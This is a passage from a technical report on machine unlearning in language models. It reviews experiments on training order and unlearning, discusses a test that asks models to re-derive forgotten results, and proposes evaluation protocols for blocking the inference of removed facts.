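The objection applies more strongly to the experiments on language models, which stopped after relatively few steps and did not compare the results with retrained models. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets. They varied where in the training order the models learned to refuse unsafe requests, then used gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified version of NPO to unlearn the refusals.

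The order made a large difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, but by 2.9 when it had learned them last. In almost every case, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the model had learned the material. The effect on mathematical ability also varied with the order, by more than 20 percentage points in the two largest models.

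The order of training also affected whether forgetting spread to other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter model two phrasings of the same unsafe answer and a refusal, in all six possible orders, then made it unlearn one of the phrasings. This made the other phrasing much less likely in only two of the six orders. A test on one model may therefore be a poor guide to how the same method will work on a model with a different training history.

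Yu and colleagues conclude that a method cannot have all three of these properties when a model has trained in stages:

- **Path independence:** it works without knowing the order in which the model was trained.
- **Retrain equivalence:** its result matches a model retrained without the forget set.
- **Locality:** it uses only gradients from the forget set.

A developer has to give up locality, path independence, or the goal of matching a retrained model. Giving up locality means also using retained data, which takes more computation and could reinforce facts that support the inference. A company that trained the model could give up path independence and adapt the method to its training records, but somebody who downloaded the model usually could not. Giving up the goal of matching a retrained model loses little for latent information, because a match would not have prevented the inference.

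The result does not apply to methods that use retained data (such as the retain-set versions of gradient ascent and NPO), prepare for unlearning during training (such as SISA and removable weights), or have formal guarantees based on stronger assumptions.

### When deriving the answer again counts as success

For privacy or safety, a model that works out a forgotten fact has failed the test. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes nearly the same test but treats working out the answer as success, because the aim is to find out whether a language model can discover scientific results or only repeats what it has read.

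The tester picks a known result, such as a theorem, and lists everything that leads to it: other statements of the theorem, paraphrases, intermediate lemmas and chains of reasoning that would reconstruct it. Yang calls this list the forget-closure. The tester makes the model forget the whole list, then checks for leaks with paraphrased questions, multi-hop questions and brief retraining. Finally, the model is given only basic axioms and tools and must prove the theorem again. A program such as Lean checks the proof.

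Yang also suggests removing the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way of finding one string of text inside another, then asking the model to reinvent it. Hidden test cases would check the resulting program. Yang's position paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether current unlearning methods could remove a forget-closure well enough.

The scope problem is especially clear in Yang's proposal. A provable theorem follows from its axioms, so a list of "everything that implies the theorem" would have to include the axioms. Yang avoids this by letting the model keep them, but somebody still has to decide which statements count as axioms and which as lemmas. By the standard of deep unlearning, with rules covering all of logic, the theorem would never count as forgotten while the axioms remained. Unlearning can, however, change how much work the derivation takes. The same is true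 of deriving a toxin's formula from school chemistry, where a useful test would measure the effort, expertise and number of attempts required.

If unlearning has made the model worse at reasoning, the model may fail to derive the result. Yang's test would then underestimate its ability to make discoveries, and a safety test would overestimate how well unlearning had worked. Leftover memories matter more for Yang's test, because a model that recalls a lemma it was supposed to forget has not discovered anything. It makes no difference to Lucy whether the model remembered her whereabouts or worked them out, but the developer would need to know which to fix the problem.

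### A proposed test protocol

The following protocol is this report's own proposal. It combines parts of the tests above, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

The test starts before unlearning, with two lists of questions that the method's developer does not see. One list covers consequences of the target, such as which time zone Lucy will be in on Saturday and whether she could meet someone for lunch near the White House. The other covers the supporting facts, which here are her visit and John's address. The tester should repeat this for many invented people in different cities, so that a model can't do well by always answering "Washington". Asking each question about the wrong person also helps, because it shows how often the model would give the right answer by chance.

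After unlearning, the model answers every question several times with written reasoning and several times without, because less likely answers may still reveal the target fact. The tester should score the reasoning as well as the answer. Results for each target fact matter more than the average, since one remaining way to infer a fact is enough to reveal it.

The tester then supplies some of the supporting facts in the prompt. This can show which piece of information the model still has:

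| Supplied in the prompt | What a correct answer about Lucy suggests |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | The model has stored the conclusion or can still combine both facts |
| Lucy's visit to John | The model still links John to Washington, or has stored the conclusion |
| John's address | The model still knows about the visit, or has stored the conclusion |
| Both facts | The model can still combine facts that it reads |

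A correct answer in the last case should not count against unlearning, because any competent reader could give it. But if the model answers wrongly, it has lost some of its ability to reason or has learned to avoid the word "Washington" in connection with Lucy, and its other wrong answers are then weak evidence of forgetting.

The tester next runs a relearning test, retraining the model on the conclusions for some of the invented people and checking whether the conclusions for the others return. The tester must also give the same retraining to a model that never learned about any of these people, to measure how much improvement comes from learning the question format.

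The protocol also needs two retrained controls. One has trained without any document that states the target, but with all the supporting facts. The other has trained without the supporting facts as well. If $a_{\text{edit}}$, $a_{\text{stated}}$ and $a_{\text{support}}$ are the accuracies on the consequence questions of the edited model and of these two controls, in that order, the share of the inference that remains is

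$$r=\frac{a_{\text{edit}}-a_{\text{support}}}{a_{\text{stated}}-a_{\text{support}}}.$$

Suppose the control with the supporting facts gets 80% of the questions right, the control without them gets 20%, and the edited model gets 35%. Then $r=15/60=0.25$. A value of 1 would mean the edit prevented inference no better than ordinary retraining, and 0 would mean the edited model scores no better than one that never had the supporting facts. If the two controls score about the same, the supporting facts did not help answer the questions, and the tester needs different questions.

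Finally, the tester plots collateral loss against distance from the target, as in a ripple-effect curve, but lists separately the facts that the method had to remove to block the inference, along with any other facts that depend on them. Otherwise, a method that removes John's address on purpose would look worse than one that leaves it in place. The curve should include facts whose gradients resemble those of the removed facts, such as other people's addresses, even if they are unrelated to Lucy or John.

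Retraining control models is affordable only when the models are small. For a large commercial model, a developer could still do everything except calculate $r$. The invented facts should preferably be mixed with ordinary text in the small models' original training data, since facts added later by fine-tuning seem easier to remove and harder for models to combine.

### A missing experiment

Researchers have shown that models can infer a value from scattered observations, and others have tested whether models can use or recover facts after unlearning. The literature seems to lack an important experiment that combines the two by removing only the inferred value and leaving the observations alone. The design below is also this report's own proposal.

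The researchers would train a model on observations about several hundred code-named places, such as their distances from known cities, without stating which city each name stands for. In a second training run, they would give the same code names to different cities. They would then keep only the names that the model can identify without written reasoning, because it has probably stored the conclusions for those.

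Next, they would apply an unlearning method to half of these names, using a forget set containing only the identities ("City 50337 is Paris"). One version would include the distances in the retain set and another would omit them. Right after unlearning, they would ask the model for the identities again, with and without reasoning, and check whether it could still predict the distances.

They would then train copies of the edited model a little further, each on a different text:

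- the original distances for the unlearned names, which the model was always allowed to keep
- distances for the other code names, in the same wording
- unrelated text of the same length.

The test would use the original distances to train both the edited model and a new model that has never seen the unlearned names. If the identities return only after training on those distances, and about as slowly as in the new model, the edit removed the stored conclusion and the model learned it again from the distances. A much faster return would suggest that the edit left traces. If the identities also return after training on other names or unrelated text, the edit probably only suppressed them.

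Testing how well the model predicts distances matters as much as testing whether it can identify the city. If a model can no longer identify City 50337 and becomes equally bad at predicting distances to it, that would suggest that no unlearning method can remove one ability without the other. If the model still predicts the distances well, it could work out the city's identity again by writing them down and reasoning about them.

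The researchers could then repeat the experiment, deleting 50%, 90% and 99% of the observations along with the identity. This would give a first measurement of how much evidence must be deleted for an inferred value to stay forgotten. A developer would need to know this to make a model forget the home town of the woman whose posts about buses and weather reveal it.
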